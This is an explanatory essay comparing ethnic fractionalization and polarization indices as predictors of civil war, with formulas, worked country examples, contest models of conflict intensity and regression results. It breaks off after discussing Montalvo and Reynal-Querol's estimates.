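# Ethnic polarization versus fractionalization as predictors of civil conflict

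## What do fractionalization and polarization measure?

Ethnic fractionalization and ethnic polarization each summarize in one number how a country's population divides into ethnic groups. Fractionalization (F) is the probability that two people chosen at random belong to different groups, so it rises as groups become more numerous and smaller. Polarization measures how close a country is to being split into two groups of equal size, whose members are similar to each other but very different from the other group. Economists and political scientists disagree about which measure, if either, helps predict where civil wars are likely.

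Civil wars have been the main form of large-scale organized killing since 1945. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2003) counted about 127 civil wars in 73 countries between 1945 and 1999, which killed at least 16.2 million people. Wars between states killed about a fifth as many over the same years.

Donald Horowitz argued in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985) that ethnic conflict is worst where a large ethnic minority faces an ethnic majority, while very homogeneous and very diverse countries are both relatively calm. Part of his reasoning is that if people vote by ethnicity, a majority group can win every national election, and the minority knows it. In a country of many small groups, none can govern alone, so each needs allies, and coalitions can shift.

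The first large statistical studies found little sign that ethnic make-up helped predict civil war. Fearon and Laitin concluded that more diverse countries were no more likely to have a civil war than less diverse countries with similar incomes. In *Greed and grievance in civil war*, Collier and Hoeffler (2004) found that the variables most obviously related to grievance explained little about where wars broke out, while economic variables explained considerably more.

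But these studies usually measured F, and Horowitz never claimed that a high F was dangerous. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol suggested in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars* (2005) that the studies had used the wrong measure, and they proposed a measure of polarization to replace F.

### How researchers count civil wars

Testing any of this requires a rule for what counts as a civil war, usually a minimum number of deaths. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which keeps one of the standard lists, includes a conflict between a government and an organized opponent once it kills at least 25 people in battle in a year. PRIO calls a conflict a "war" only if it kills more than 1,000 in a year. It classes conflicts as intermediate if they pass 25 deaths a year and reach 1,000 in total.

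The choice changes the picture a good deal, as Montalvo and Reynal-Querol's tabulation for 138 countries from 1960 to 1999 makes plain:

| Threshold | Share of single years in conflict | Share of five-year periods | Share of countries, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 deaths a year | 15.2% | 22.2% | 53.6% |
| 25 a year and 1,000 in total | 10.8% | 14.4% | 33.1% |
| 1,000 deaths a year | 5.9% | 10.1% | 29.2% |

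More than half the world's countries had a civil conflict in those forty years at the lowest threshold, but fewer than a third did at the highest. Fearon and Laitin instead require 1,000 deaths over the whole conflict, an average of at least 100 a year, and at least 100 dead on each side. Collier and Hoeffler require 1,000 combat-related deaths a year, with each side suffering at least 5 percent of them. The conditions about both sides are meant to exclude massacres of people who could not fight back. All these thresholds are absolute numbers, which a large country reaches more easily than a small one, so nearly every study also controls for population.

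The second choice, between studying onset and studying incidence, matters more for what follows. Onset counts only the periods in which a new civil war starts, while incidence counts every period in which the country has a civil war, including one that began earlier. For example, Collier and Hoeffler's list has a war in Sri Lanka starting in July 1983 and still running when their data end in 1999. If we divide the years into five-year periods, that war counts as four periods of incidence but only one of onset.

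Incidence therefore depends on both how often wars start and how long they last, and duration has a large influence. Fearon and Laitin found that about 2.31 civil wars had started each year since 1945, while only about 1.85 had ended. As unfinished wars accumulated, the average age of a war in progress rose from two years in 1947 to about fifteen in 1999. Esteban and Mayoral stress in their survey of the field, *Social divisions and Conflict*, that the factors behind a conflict's onset differ from those behind its persistence or intensity. So an index of ethnic make-up could predict incidence well and onset badly without the two results contradicting each other.

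### What the early studies found

The standard tool for studying a yes-or-no outcome such as war is logit regression. It estimates how much each characteristic of a country raises or lowers the odds of war, holding the other characteristics in the model fixed. By convention, an estimate is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one so far from zero less than 5 percent of the time. As a rule of thumb, the estimate has to be at least about twice its standard error, which measures its imprecision.

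Fearon and Laitin ran such a regression for onset on 6,327 country-years (one country observed for one year). The coefficient on ethnic fractionalization was 0.166, with a standard error of 0.373, which is far from statistically significant. Each $1,000 less in income per head was associated with 41 percent higher odds of a war starting in a given year. Diversity was strongly associated with war before they controlled for income, but the association disappeared once they did. When they repeated the regression for wars they had classed as ethnic or partly ethnic, where diversity ought to matter most, the coefficient barely changed.

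This null result does not rule out a moderate effect. The estimate of 0.166 means that moving from a country with a single group to one where no two people share a group raises the odds of war by 18 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a cut of about 43 percent to somewhat more than a doubling. The regression does show that diversity, as F measures it, does not stand out as a predictor of war the way income does.

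If diversity helps to make a country poor, and poverty helps to bring on war, then controlling for income removes part of diversity's effect on war. Fearon and Laitin concede this, but reply that the violence would then come from the weakness of poor states, which struggle to police their countryside, rather than from ethnic antagonism. That seems a fair reply if the question is about mechanism, but less satisfying if one only wants to know which countries are at risk.

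Collier and Hoeffler's raw figures show the same pattern. Average F was 0.53 in five-year periods when a war broke out and 0.39 in periods when none did. But the countries that went to war also had less than half the average income of those that didn't.

In an earlier paper, *On Economic Causes of Civil War*, Collier and Hoeffler (1998) did find a significant relationship between fractionalization and civil war, but it was nonlinear. Highly fractionalized societies had no greater risk of war than homogeneous ones, which is close to what Horowitz had described. A regression that tests only for a steady rise or fall with F can easily miss this pattern.

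Both teams had already tried something closer to Horowitz's idea, which complicates the argument that they used the wrong number. Fearon and Laitin added to their regression a marker for countries with an ethnic majority and a minority of at least 8 percent of the population. The estimate had the wrong sign and was far from significant. Collier and Hoeffler calculated a polarization index and found that it averaged 0.076 in periods when war broke out and 0.077 in periods when it did not. Both tests are fairly crude, because the first sorts countries into only two groups and the second compares averages without controlling for anything else.

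### Fractionalization

Write π for a group's share of the population, so that a group with 30 percent of the people has π = 0.30. Fractionalization is

F = 1 − Σπ²

where Σ means "add up over all the groups". The formula follows directly from the definition. The chance that the first person drawn belongs to a given group is π, and the chance that the second does too is again π, so both belong to it with probability π². Adding this up over all the groups gives the chance that the two people match. Subtracting from one gives the chance that they do not. Economists will recognize Σπ² as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which they use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

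Esteban and Mayoral list three properties of F. For a fixed number of groups, it is highest when they are all the same size. Among societies with equal groups, it rises with the number of groups. Splitting any group in two also raises it. This last property is sensible in a measure of diversity but fits poorly with Horowitz's argument, because a researcher who expects war to rise steadily with F is in effect predicting that splitting a group always makes war more likely.

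### The RQ index

Marta Reynal-Querol proposed an alternative in 2002, and it carries her initials. The RQ index is a polarization measure that uses group sizes only and runs from 0 to 1:

RQ = 4Σπ²(1 − π)

RQ can also be written as 1 − Σπ(1 − 2π)², which is less convenient to calculate but easier to interpret. The term (1 − 2π) is zero for a group with exactly half the population and grows in absolute value as the group's share moves away from half in either direction. RQ is therefore one minus the average, across everyone in the country, of how far each person's group is from half the population, with the gaps squared so that large ones count more. It equals 1 when there are two equal groups.

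Fractionalization can also be written as F = Σπ(1 − π), where each term is the chance that the first person drawn comes from a given group and the second does not. The squaring in the first form of RQ multiplies each of these terms by π once more, which gives every group's contribution a further weight equal to the group's size. Small groups therefore add very little to RQ. For example, a group with 50 percent of the population is ten times larger than a group with 5 percent, but it contributes only about five times as much to F (0.25 against 0.0475) and about 53 times as much to RQ (0.125 against 0.0024, before the multiplication by four).

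Esteban and Mayoral mention another interpretation of RQ, based on drawing three people at random rather than two. The index is proportional to the probability that exactly two of the three belong to the same group. In a country of many tiny groups, all three probably belong to different groups, and in a homogeneous country, all three belong to the same one. A draw with exactly two from the same group is typical only when groups are few and large. Its probability peaks at 3/4, when there are two equal groups, so multiplying by 4/3 gives the index a maximum of 1.

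When a country has exactly two groups, RQ is simply twice F, and the two measures rank countries identically. They part company from the third group onward. For n groups of equal size the formulas reduce to F = 1 − 1/n and RQ = 4(n − 1)/n², which gives:

| Number of equal groups | F | RQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
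| 20 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

As the number of equal-sized groups increases, F rises toward 1, with most of the rise occurring by the fifth group. RQ peaks at two groups and then falls, slowly at first. Three equal groups still score 0.89, so a high RQ does not by itself mean that a society is divided into two camps.

When groups are unequal in size, splitting one of them can raise or lower RQ, depending on which one splits. In a country divided 80–20, F is 0.32 and RQ is 0.64. If the minority splits into two groups of 10 percent, F rises to 0.34 and RQ falls to 0.58. If the majority instead splits into two groups of 40 percent, F rises to 0.64 and RQ to 0.90. This fits Horowitz's argument reasonably well, since a dominant group does not produce a high RQ unless there is also a large minority that is not divided into many groups.

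RQ is also finer-grained than the yes-or-no marker that Fearon and Laitin tried. The marker has the same value for a country split 92–8 and one split 51–49, because both have a majority and a minority of at least 8 percent. RQ is 0.29 for the first and 1.00 for the second.

### Identification and alienation

Reynal-Querol's formula is a special case of a measure that the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed in 1994, in *On the Measurement of Polarization*, with income differences in mind.

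Their starting point was that polarization is different from inequality. Suppose money moves from richer to less rich people above the median, and from less poor to poorer people below it, until everyone above the median has one income and everyone below it has another. Every transfer reduces inequality, but the society goes from a smooth spread of incomes to two blocs with nobody in between. Capturing that change requires a separate measure of polarization.

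Esteban and Ray proposed measuring polarization by adding up the antagonism between individuals. Antagonism is the product of alienation, the distance a person feels from someone in another group, and identification, the sense of belonging to one's own group, which grows with the group's size. A person who differs from everyone else may therefore feel very alienated but add almost nothing to polarization, because they have no one to identify with.

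In symbols, let d be the distance between group i and group j, and let identification be the group's share raised to some power s. A member of group i then feels antagonism of π_i^s × d toward each member of group j. There are π_i × π_j such pairs of people, measured as shares of the population. Adding up over all pairs of groups gives the Esteban-Ray measure:

P = K × ΣΣ π_i^(1+s) × π_j × d

K is only a scaling constant, while the exponent s sets how strongly group size increases antagonism. Esteban and Ray showed that s must be greater than zero and at most about 1.6 for the measure to satisfy the conditions they thought any polarization measure should meet.

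F and RQ both belong to this family if we replace real distances with a d that is 0 within a group and 1 between any two groups. The sum is then exactly F when s is 0, which removes identification, and exactly RQ when s is 1 and K is 4. The choice between the indices therefore depends on whether people's antagonism toward outsiders increases with the size of their own group, as RQ implies, or is the same whether that group has a thousand members or ten million, as F implies.

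Montalvo and Reynal-Querol dropped distances because distance between ethnic groups is hard to measure, and because they thought antagonism depends more on the line between "we" and "you" than on how far apart the two sides are. They also reported that with 0/1 distances, s = 1 is the only exponent for which the index keeps a version of the polarization properties, so researchers don't have to choose one. But in RQ, two groups with nearly identical languages are as far apart as two groups with nothing in common, and later work on linguistic distance reopened the question of whether to drop distances.

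### Guatemala and Tanzania

Guatemala's population, in the data that Montalvo and Reynal-Querol used, is 55 percent Ladino, 42 percent Maya and 3 percent other groups. For fractionalization, the squared shares are 0.3025, 0.1764 and 0.0009, which sum to 0.48, so F is 0.52. For the RQ index, each squared share is multiplied by the share of everybody else:

- Ladino: 0.3025 × 0.45 = 0.1361
- Maya: 0.1764 × 0.58 = 0.1023
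- Others: 0.0009 × 0.97 = 0.0009

The sum is 0.2393, and multiplying it by four gives a polarization score of 0.96. Guatemala is therefore close to the maximum for polarization, although its fractionalization is middling.

Tanzania is the reverse case, with an RQ of 0.27 and an F of 0.96, about what 24 equal groups would produce. Two Tanzanians drawn at random almost never share a group, and no group is large enough to rival the rest. Collier and Hoeffler list no civil war in Tanzania between 1960 and 1999, though it would be among the most dangerous places in the world if F measured danger. They list two in Guatemala, from 1966 to 1972 and from 1978 to 1984.

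Comparing pairs of countries like this cannot settle which measure better predicts civil war, because other countries in the same data do not fit the pattern. Uganda's scores (F 0.93, RQ 0.28) are similar to Tanzania's, but it had civil wars in 1966 and from 1980 to 1988. Rwanda's polarization score is below average, at 0.40, because one of its groups is much larger than the other, yet it had wars in the 1960s and the 1990s. Fiji has an RQ of 0.93 but is not on the list of civil wars.

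Across all 138 countries, F and RQ rise together when F is low, have no particular relationship in the middle range, and move in opposite directions when F is high. Esteban and Mayoral describe RQ as essentially a quadratic function of F in the data, so a plot of RQ against F looks like an arch. If the risk of war follows the same arch, early studies that fit a straight line to F would average the rise on one side with the fall on the other, and may well find no effect.

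Errors in the list of groups carry over into both indices. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol took their shares mainly from the *World Christian Encyclopedia* and kept only what they judged to be the most important ethnic divisions. The traditional index of fractionalization is based on a Soviet atlas from the 1960s. The choice of source seems to matter little for F, since their version has correlations of 0.83 and 0.86 with two others. But how finely the groups are divided can matter a lot for a particular country. If a coder divided Guatemala's Maya into four equal language communities instead of counting them as one people, F would rise from 0.52 to 0.65 and RQ would drop from 0.96 to 0.71.

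The choice between ethnicity and religion matters even more in Nigeria. The country has many small ethnic groups, giving it an F of 0.89 and an RQ of 0.40. But it is also 49 percent Christian and 45 percent Muslim, so its RQ by religion is roughly 0.94. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one is relevant to the risk of war depends on whether people would fight along ethnic or religious lines. Researchers have to assume an answer before they apply the formulas.

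### Other indices that satisfy the same axioms

Esteban and Ray defended their measure with axioms, conditions that any reasonable index of polarization should satisfy. The first was that multiplying two populations by the same number should not change which is more polarized. The other three concerned societies with three groups. Polarization should rise when two small groups that are close together, and face a much larger one, merge; when a middle group moves toward the smaller of the two groups at the ends; and when people leave a middle group in equal numbers for the two ends. Esteban and Ray derived the formula for P, in which distance enters proportionally, from these conditions, and stressed how few measures satisfied them.

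Thirty years later, Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, showed that many more measures satisfy the same axioms. The original proof treats people as infinitely divisible, so a group can have any positive size, even a thousandth of one person. Once a group has to contain at least one whole person, the axioms no longer require antagonism to be proportional to distance. Antagonism must still be the product of a power of group size and a function of distance, but that function can be any continuous one that starts at zero, never falls, and never flattens out as distance grows, such as the square of distance.

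They also worked out what each axiom contributes. The axiom about merging small groups amounts to requiring that identification matter (s above zero). The axiom about the moving middle group amounts to requiring that each further step of distance add at least as much alienation as the one before. The third axiom links identification and alienation by limiting s for any given treatment of distance. A researcher who doubts one condition can now drop it and keep the others. For instance, if people regard everyone beyond a certain distance as equally foreign, the researcher needs to drop only the second axiom.

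The extra freedom is useful because the original formula sometimes ranks societies in a way that few people would accept. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol start with three equal groups, evenly spaced along a line, and then move the people in the middle very close to the two ends. This leaves two clusters, so polarization should rise, but P falls when the exponent has its usual value of 1.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a third of the population is at each of the points 0, 1 and 2. With K and s both equal to 1, P is 0.30. If half of the middle group moves to 0.1 and the other half to 1.9, P falls to 0.28, but if they move all the way to 0 and 2, it rises to 0.50. P falls in the first case because the formula treats the people at 0.1 as a separate group that shares no identity with the people at 0, and the loss of identification outweighs the gain in distance. If squared distance replaces distance,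 the move to 0.1 and 1.9 raises the index from 0.44 to 0.53, as one would expect.

A null result for the standard version of P is weaker evidence than it used to be, because that version is only one of a large family of polarization measures. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol suggest revisiting studies that found such results, including work that dismissed a role for religious polarization in conflict.

The RQ index is less vulnerable on this point because its distances are always 0 or 1, so squaring them changes nothing. But it still has a severe form of the underlying weakness, because it treats two nearly identical groups as completely different if a coder lists them separately. The Maya example above shows another form of this problem.

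The larger family also has a drawback, because a researcher who can choose among dozens of admissible formulas instead of one has much more room to adjust the measure until the result looks good. A significant coefficient on a polarization index is therefore weaker evidence unless the researcher chose that index before looking at the data on wars or can show that similar indices give similar results. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol leave the search for axioms that would narrow the family again to future work.

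## Why would two large groups fight harder than many small ones?

Horowitz's worry about permanent majorities is one reason to expect conflict where two large groups face each other. Economists have added that a rebellion is easier to organize when there are few groups, and that each member's effort affects the outcome more in a large group than in a small one, which can make large groups fight harder.

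### The cost of organizing a rebellion

Collier and Hoeffler (1998) treated rebellion as a decision based on expected gains and losses. Collier (1998), in *The Political Economy of Ethnicity*, explained how a country's ethnic make-up affects that decision. Rebels have to cooperate, which is easier within an ethnic group than across groups. Would-be rebels can organize more easily in a country with two groups than in a homogeneous one, because their ethnicity sets them apart from the government's supporters. With twenty groups, rebels have to recruit across ethnic lines, so organizing becomes harder again, perhaps even harder than in the homogeneous country.

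Collier's evidence came from 97 countries, 27 of which had a civil war after 1960. The regression included both fractionalization (F) and its square, so the estimated risk could rise and then fall as F increased. The estimated risk peaked at an F of 0.45, the score of a country split roughly 66–34 between two groups. But the estimates for the two terms were only 1.35 and 1.60 times their standard errors, short of the usual cutoff of about two. Closely related terms can matter jointly even if neither passes alone, but Collier reported no joint test, so I would call this evidence suggestive at best.

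The same pattern was a little clearer in a smaller sample of 47 countries, where Collier looked at whether minor rebellions grew into civil wars. The ratios were 1.92 and 1.85, and income no longer had a significant effect. Collier explained this by arguing that people choose whether to join a rebellion but cannot freely leave it. What they could earn elsewhere therefore matters less once fighting has started, and splits among rebel commanders matter more.

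Collier and Hoeffler moved away from this account in later papers. In *Greed and grievance in civil wars* (2002), they reported that greater ethnic and religious diversity reduced the risk of conflict. This finding fits the claim that many groups make rebellion hard to organize, but not the claim that two groups make it easier than one. They described the 2004 version as a considerable revision of their earlier work.

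The argument also may not hold for a small group that wants its own region to secede, because that group may not need anyone else's help. And it explains only whether a rebellion starts, not how hard the two sides would then fight.

### A model of the fight itself

In *Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization*, Esteban and Ray (2011) model conflict as a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort put into fighting, including money, time and personal risk. A group that contributes 30 percent of the effort has a 30 percent chance of winning. The burden on each person grows faster than their effort, so in the simplest version a person who doubles their effort bears four times the burden.

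The groups fight over a prize worth one unit per person in the country. A share λ of the prize, called its publicness, is public, meaning that its value to each winner does not shrink as the winning group grows. The rest is private, and the winners have to divide it among themselves. *Ethnicity and Conflict* (Esteban, Mayoral and Ray 2012) gives political power, control over policy and religious dominance as examples of public prizes, and government posts, tax breaks and income from natural resources as examples of private ones.

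When groups fight over a private prize, each member of a smaller group gains more from winning. If a group with half the population captures the country's oil revenue, each member receives twice the national average. If a group with a tenth of the population captures it, each member receives ten times the average. But if the groups were fighting over which religion the state should favor, a member of the larger group would have just as much to gain as a member of the smaller one.

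Individuals still have to decide whether to contribute. Someone who joins the fighting bears the whole burden, while everyone in the group shares the benefit, so a selfish person would rather leave the fighting to others. Esteban and Ray deal with this free-rider problem through cohesion (α), the weight that each member gives to every other member's gains relative to their own. When α is 0, people care only about themselves, and when it is 1, the group acts as a single agent. Cohesion might come from altruism, or from leaders who monitor their members and use promises and threats.

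Suppose for now that α is 1 and that all groups are the same size and equally far apart, with distances of 1. Each group raises its spending until one more unit would cost as much as it gains. When no group wants to change its spending given what the others are doing, the model gives

intensity = π × (1 − π) × [λ + (1 − λ)/π]

where π is each group's share of the population. Intensity is the amount spent per head multiplied by the cost of the last unit spent. In the simplest version, it equals the square of spending per head.

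The first factor, π, appears because one more unit of effort from every member adds more to a large group's total than to a small group's. The second, (1 − π), is the chance of losing, and a group that will probably win anyway has less to gain from trying harder. The term in brackets is what victory is worth to each member.

With a purely public prize, the bracket equals 1 and intensity is π(1 − π). This is highest for two groups and falls as the groups become smaller, because each person's effort does less to change the outcome. With a purely private prize, the bracket is 1/π, which cancels the first π. Members of a small group have less influence over the result, but they gain proportionately more if they win. Intensity is then 1 − π, the chance of losing, which rises with the number of groups.

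### The formula

In the general case, groups can differ in size and in how far apart they are. Esteban and Ray show that in a large population

intensity ≈ α[λP + (1 − λ)F]

P is the polarization measure from the previous section with K and s set to 1. When all distances are 1, P is a quarter of the RQ index. F is fractionalization.

So the formula does not choose between the two indices. Polarization matters to the extent that the prize is public, and fractionalization matters to the extent that it is private. Distance affects only the public part, because people who lose an oil field do not get any of the revenue whoever wins it, but people who lose control of policy would rather lose it to a group that wants similar things. (Resentment at seeing a particular rival get the oil counts as part of the public prize.)

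Cohesion multiplies everything else. The full version of the formula adds two terms for purely selfish motives, but both are divided by the size of the population, so they hardly matter in a country of millions. Suppose two equal groups make up a population of ten million and the prize is half public. Intensity is 0.375 if cohesion is 1, about 0.004 if cohesion is 0.01, and less than one ten-millionth if cohesion is zero. Even slight concern for the group raises intensity greatly, because each member counts a small fraction of the gains of millions of other people.

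If all groups are equally cohesive, α does not affect which of two societies would fight harder. Esteban and Ray also consider that people may sacrifice more for some causes than for others, for instance more for a civil-rights movement than for a share of natural resources. In one version they set α equal to λ. Conflict over a purely private prize then disappears in a large population because nobody is willing to fight for the group, but the comparison between two societies with the same λ does not change.

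### Two groups against ten

The formula is exact when all groups are the same size and the same total distance from their rivals, so equal groups make a convenient test. In this test, α = 1 and all distances equal 1.

For two equal groups, P is 0.25 and F is 0.5, so intensity is 0.25λ + 0.5(1 − λ), or 0.5 − 0.25λ. For ten equal groups, P is 0.09 and F is 0.9, so intensity is 0.9 − 0.81λ. The two intensities are equal when 0.56λ = 0.4, or λ ≈ 0.71. Two groups therefore fight harder than ten only if more than about 71 percent of the prize is public.

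| Publicness (λ) | Two groups | Three groups | Ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

The threshold of 0.71 is calculated from the formula, and nobody has observed it in real wars. I still find it useful because it suggests that two large groups are not always the worst case. The threshold is higher, about 0.86, when two groups are compared with three, and it falls toward two-thirds as the number of groups grows. If less than two-thirds of the prize is public, two equal groups fight less hard than any larger number of equal groups. If no more than half of it is public, every additional group makes the fighting worse.

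The threshold also depends on assumptions that are hard to check. If the distance between every pair of groups were 0.5 instead of 1, winning control of policy would matter less to everyone, and the threshold would rise to 0.83.

Differences in cohesion could matter even more. Esteban and Ray think larger groups are probably, though not inevitably, less cohesive. If each of the ten small groups were twice as cohesive as each of the two large ones, the two large groups would fight harder only when λ exceeded about 0.95. If the two large groups were twice as cohesive, they would fight harder whatever the prize. So a modest difference in cohesion can change whether two large groups fight harder than many small ones, and cohesion is much harder to measure than group size.

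### Small groups and private prizes

A small group can put up a strong fight over a private prize. Consider two fully cohesive groups with 80 and 20 percent of the population. If the prize is public, everyone spends the same amount in the simplest version of the model, so the groups' chances of winning are 80 and 20 percent. If it is private, each member of the minority has four times as much to gain as a member of the majority and spends twice as much, which raises the minority's chance of winning to a third.

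The economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups are worse than small ones at pursuing their common interests, partly because each member gets a smaller share of the gains. In the 80–20 example, each member of the large group does contribute less, but the group's numbers more than make up for it. Esteban and Ray showed in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001) that this holds more generally. If costs rise at least as steeply as in the simplest version, larger groups are more likely to win however private the prize is. If costs rise less steeply, the prize must be at least partly public for larger groups to have this advantage.

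The same example shows why the formula is only approximate when groups are unequal. It assumes each group's chance of winning equals its population share. When the prize is private, this ignores the minority's extra effort, so the formula gives an intensity of 0.32 when the exact answer is 0.40. With a public prize and several groups, the formula usually overestimates intensity, because small groups contribute less than their share of the population.

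Esteban and Ray checked how much this matters by simulating many random divisions of a population into five groups. When all distances were equal, the correlation between the formula and the exact solution was 0.99 for a purely private prize and 0.88 for a purely public one. When distances varied, the correlation for a public prize rose to 0.97. Even with a high correlation, the formula's results could still be consistently too high or too low, so it is better for ranking societies than for predicting how much they would spend. It was most accurate at high levels of conflict.

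In *Groups in conflict*, Mayoral and Ray (2022) infer from the theory that the groups in a conflict should tend to be small when the prize is private, such as an oil field, and large when it is public, such as the country's official religion. This seems to me a better way to put the theory than asking which kind of country is more dangerous, since the same country can contain both kinds of prize.

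### When the cost of war keeps the peace

So far the model takes a conflict as already under way and predicts how hard the groups fight. Esteban and Ray warn against using it to explain why civil wars start, a question they had taken up in an earlier paper, *Polarization, Fractionalization and Conflict* (2008). The model in that paper has two stages. First, each group compares what it gets in peace with what it would expect to get from war. Then, if any group prefers war, they all fight a contest like the one above. The prize is entirely public, all distances are 1, and the political system determines how much influence each group has in peacetime.

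If the prize is worth 1, a group with a chance p of winning expects p(1 + p)/2 from war after the cost of fighting. Two equal groups each have an even chance of winning, but each expects only 0.375 because fighting costs it 0.125. In a country split 90–10, the war is less intense and costs each group only 0.045.

Groups accept a wider range of peace settlements when war would be more harmful to them. In the 50–50 country, each group prefers peace if it has at least 37.5 percent of the influence, so both accept any split from 37.5–62.5 to 62.5–37.5. In the 90–10 country, the larger group needs at least 85.5 percent and the smaller one at least 5.5 percent, which leaves a much narrower range. If the constitution gave both groups equal influence regardless of size, the 50–50 country would stay at peace, but in a country where one group had more than about 62 percent of the population, that group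 would prefer war.

Polarization can therefore make war both more severe and less likely. Esteban and Ray cite the Cold War, in which the two sides avoided a direct war that would have been immensely destructive. This is a single case involving states with nuclear weapons, so I consider it weak evidence about civil wars.

With more than two groups, the danger comes from one large group facing many small ones. Suppose one group has half the population and the political system gives each group influence in proportion to its size. The large group then gets 0.5 in peace, and the model gives the following:

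| Rest of the population | Large group's expected gain from war | Spending per head if war occurs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 50% | 0.38 | 0.50 | Peace |
| Two groups of 25% | 0.42 | 0.46 | Peace |
| Four groups of 12.5% | 0.51 | 0.39 | War |
| Ten groups of 5% | 0.64 | 0.30 | War |

As the opposition fragments, war becomes less intense and more attractive to the large group. Small groups don't expect to win, so they fight less hard, and the large group wins with less effort.

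I calculated these figures from the paper's equations, and they differ from its worked example. For a country with one group of 50 percent and two of 25 percent, Esteban and Ray give the large group's expected gain as 0.837 and conclude that there would be war. Their formula gives half that, 0.418, which implies peace. The general pattern still holds after the correction, but war requires more fragmentation than the paper suggests.

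High fractionalization does not lead to war by itself. Ten equal groups with proportional influence would each get 0.1 in peace and expect only 0.055 from war, so none would start a war. F is 0.90 in that country, while the country with one group of 50 percent and ten of 5 percent goes to war with an F of only 0.73.

The results also depend heavily on the political system. If the largest group or a dictator's group holds all the influence, the other groups get nothing in peace. They can gain something from war, so in the model they always fight, and the fighting is more severe when polarization is higher.

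This last prediction is too strong, since many dictatorships go decades without a civil war. The error arises because the model sets no minimum on what a group must commit or risk to rebel. A group can commit almost nothing and still have some chance of winning, whereas real rebels risk prison or death before they have any chance at all. Adding a minimum would bring back some of what Collier emphasized, because excluded groups would then have to organize well enough to make rebellion worth the risk.

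The coordination argument implies that war is more likely to start when there are two large groups, because a rebellion is easier to organize, while the deterrence argument implies that it is less likely, because both sides have more reason to avoid one. I suspect deterrence matters more where both groups already have a substantial share of power, and coordination matters more where one is shut out. But neither model was designed to compare the two effects.

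### What if the groups could bargain?

In the two-stage model, war happens only because the division of influence is fixed. In the country with one group of 50 percent and ten of 5 percent, the large group expects 0.64 from war and the ten small groups expect about 0.14 between them, for a total of 0.78. The whole prize is worth 1, so a settlement could leave every group better off than war would. The small groups might well resent it, because it would have to give the large group a larger share of influence than its share of the population.

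*Civil War* (Blattman and Miguel 2009) describes the central question for formal theories as why groups fight at all, when the high cost of war gives them a strong incentive to settle. The usual answers are that the groups have different information, such as about each side's strength, or cannot make binding agreements. *Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2013) makes a similar point about the Coase theorem, which suggests that rational parties who can negotiate freely will reach an efficient outcome. The theorem requires complete information and the ability to compensate each other without restriction, and groups on the edge of civil war often have neither.

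A government that promises a minority a share of power may break the promise once the minority has disarmed. A minority that expects this may fight even though a deal would be better for everyone. The contest model leaves out this fear, so we can't use it to tell whether the fear is worse with two groups or with ten.

Having more parties may make bargaining harder. Gallop (2016) modeled three states in a dispute over policy, all fully informed and able to keep their promises, and found that the presence of the third state could still make war unavoidable. This suggests that two groups can avoid war more easily than more groups can, for reasons unrelated to how destructive the war would be, although the model concerns states, not ethnic groups.

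Ray (2010), in *Multiple Threats to Peace*, considered countries that can divide along several lines, such as class, region, religion and ethnicity. A settlement that satisfies every ethnic group might still leave a region or a class willing to fight. Ray showed that war can then occur even when everyone is fully informed and society can commit to transfers between groups. Having many possible lines of division made peace less stable when the prize was private and more stable when it was public. This matches the contest model's result for the number of groups, although Ray studied whether conflict starts and the contest model describes how intense it is.

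### Other simplifications

The formula that sets a group's chance of winning equal to its share of spending is convenient but may not describe real wars. Esteban and Ray show that it still applies under a fairly wide range of alternatives if "effective" spending replaces actual spending. For instance, it holds if each extra unit of effort improves a group's chances less than the one before. But if a small lead in spending is nearly decisive, their conditions can fail, and then the model may not have a single well-defined outcome.

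The model also treats a group's share of the population as a measure of its strength. Everyone faces the same costs, and there is no government with an army, police force and tax revenue. Esteban and Ray point out that a group's "size" could stand for its wealth, power or motivation as well as its numbers. That makes the theory more realistic, but indices that researchers calculate from census figures would then measure the wrong thing. If one of two equally large groups controls the army, the balance of power may be much closer to 90–10 than 50–50.

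Finally, the calculations above treat the groups as fixed before the fighting starts. Ten groups stay separate even if two alliances of five would each have a better chance of winning. If they formed two such alliances, and each held together as well as a single group would, the ten groups would fight as two.

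## Does polarization predict civil war better than fractionalization?

Both indices play a role in the contest model, so which one better predicts actual wars is an empirical question. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol tested this by entering both in the same regression, using data on 138 countries from 1960 to 1999, divided into five-year periods. The outcome was the incidence of conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths a year and 1,000 in total. They controlled for income per head, population, primary commodity exports, mountains, democracy, and whether sea or foreign territory separates part of the country from its capital.

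The table gives the coefficient on each index, with its z-score in brackets. The z-score is the coefficient divided by its standard error, and a value of about 2 or more is statistically significant.

| Regression | Polarization (RQ) | Fractionalization (F) |
|---|---|---|
| F alone | – | 1.19 (1.89) |
| RQ alone | 2.37 (2.97) | – |
| Both | 2.28 (2.23) | 0.17 (0.19) |
| Both, with markers for world regions | 2.35 (2.23) | 0.26 (0.29) |
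| Both, without Latin America | 2.12 (2.15) | 0.19 (0.21) |
| Both, without Asia | 2.61 (2.43) | −0.30 (0.32) |
| Both, without sub-Saharan Africa | 1.98 (1.32) | 0.63 (0.42) |

When the regression includes both indices, the effect of polarization shrinks only slightly, while the effect of fractionalization mostly disappears. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol took this as support for their view that earlier studies had used the wrong index.

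An increase of one standard deviation in polarization (0.24) raises the probability of civil war by 67 percent. A country with a 5 percent chance of being at war in a given five-year period would then have a chance of just over 8 percent. Moving from the average score of 0.51 to Guinea's 0.84 almost doubles the probability.

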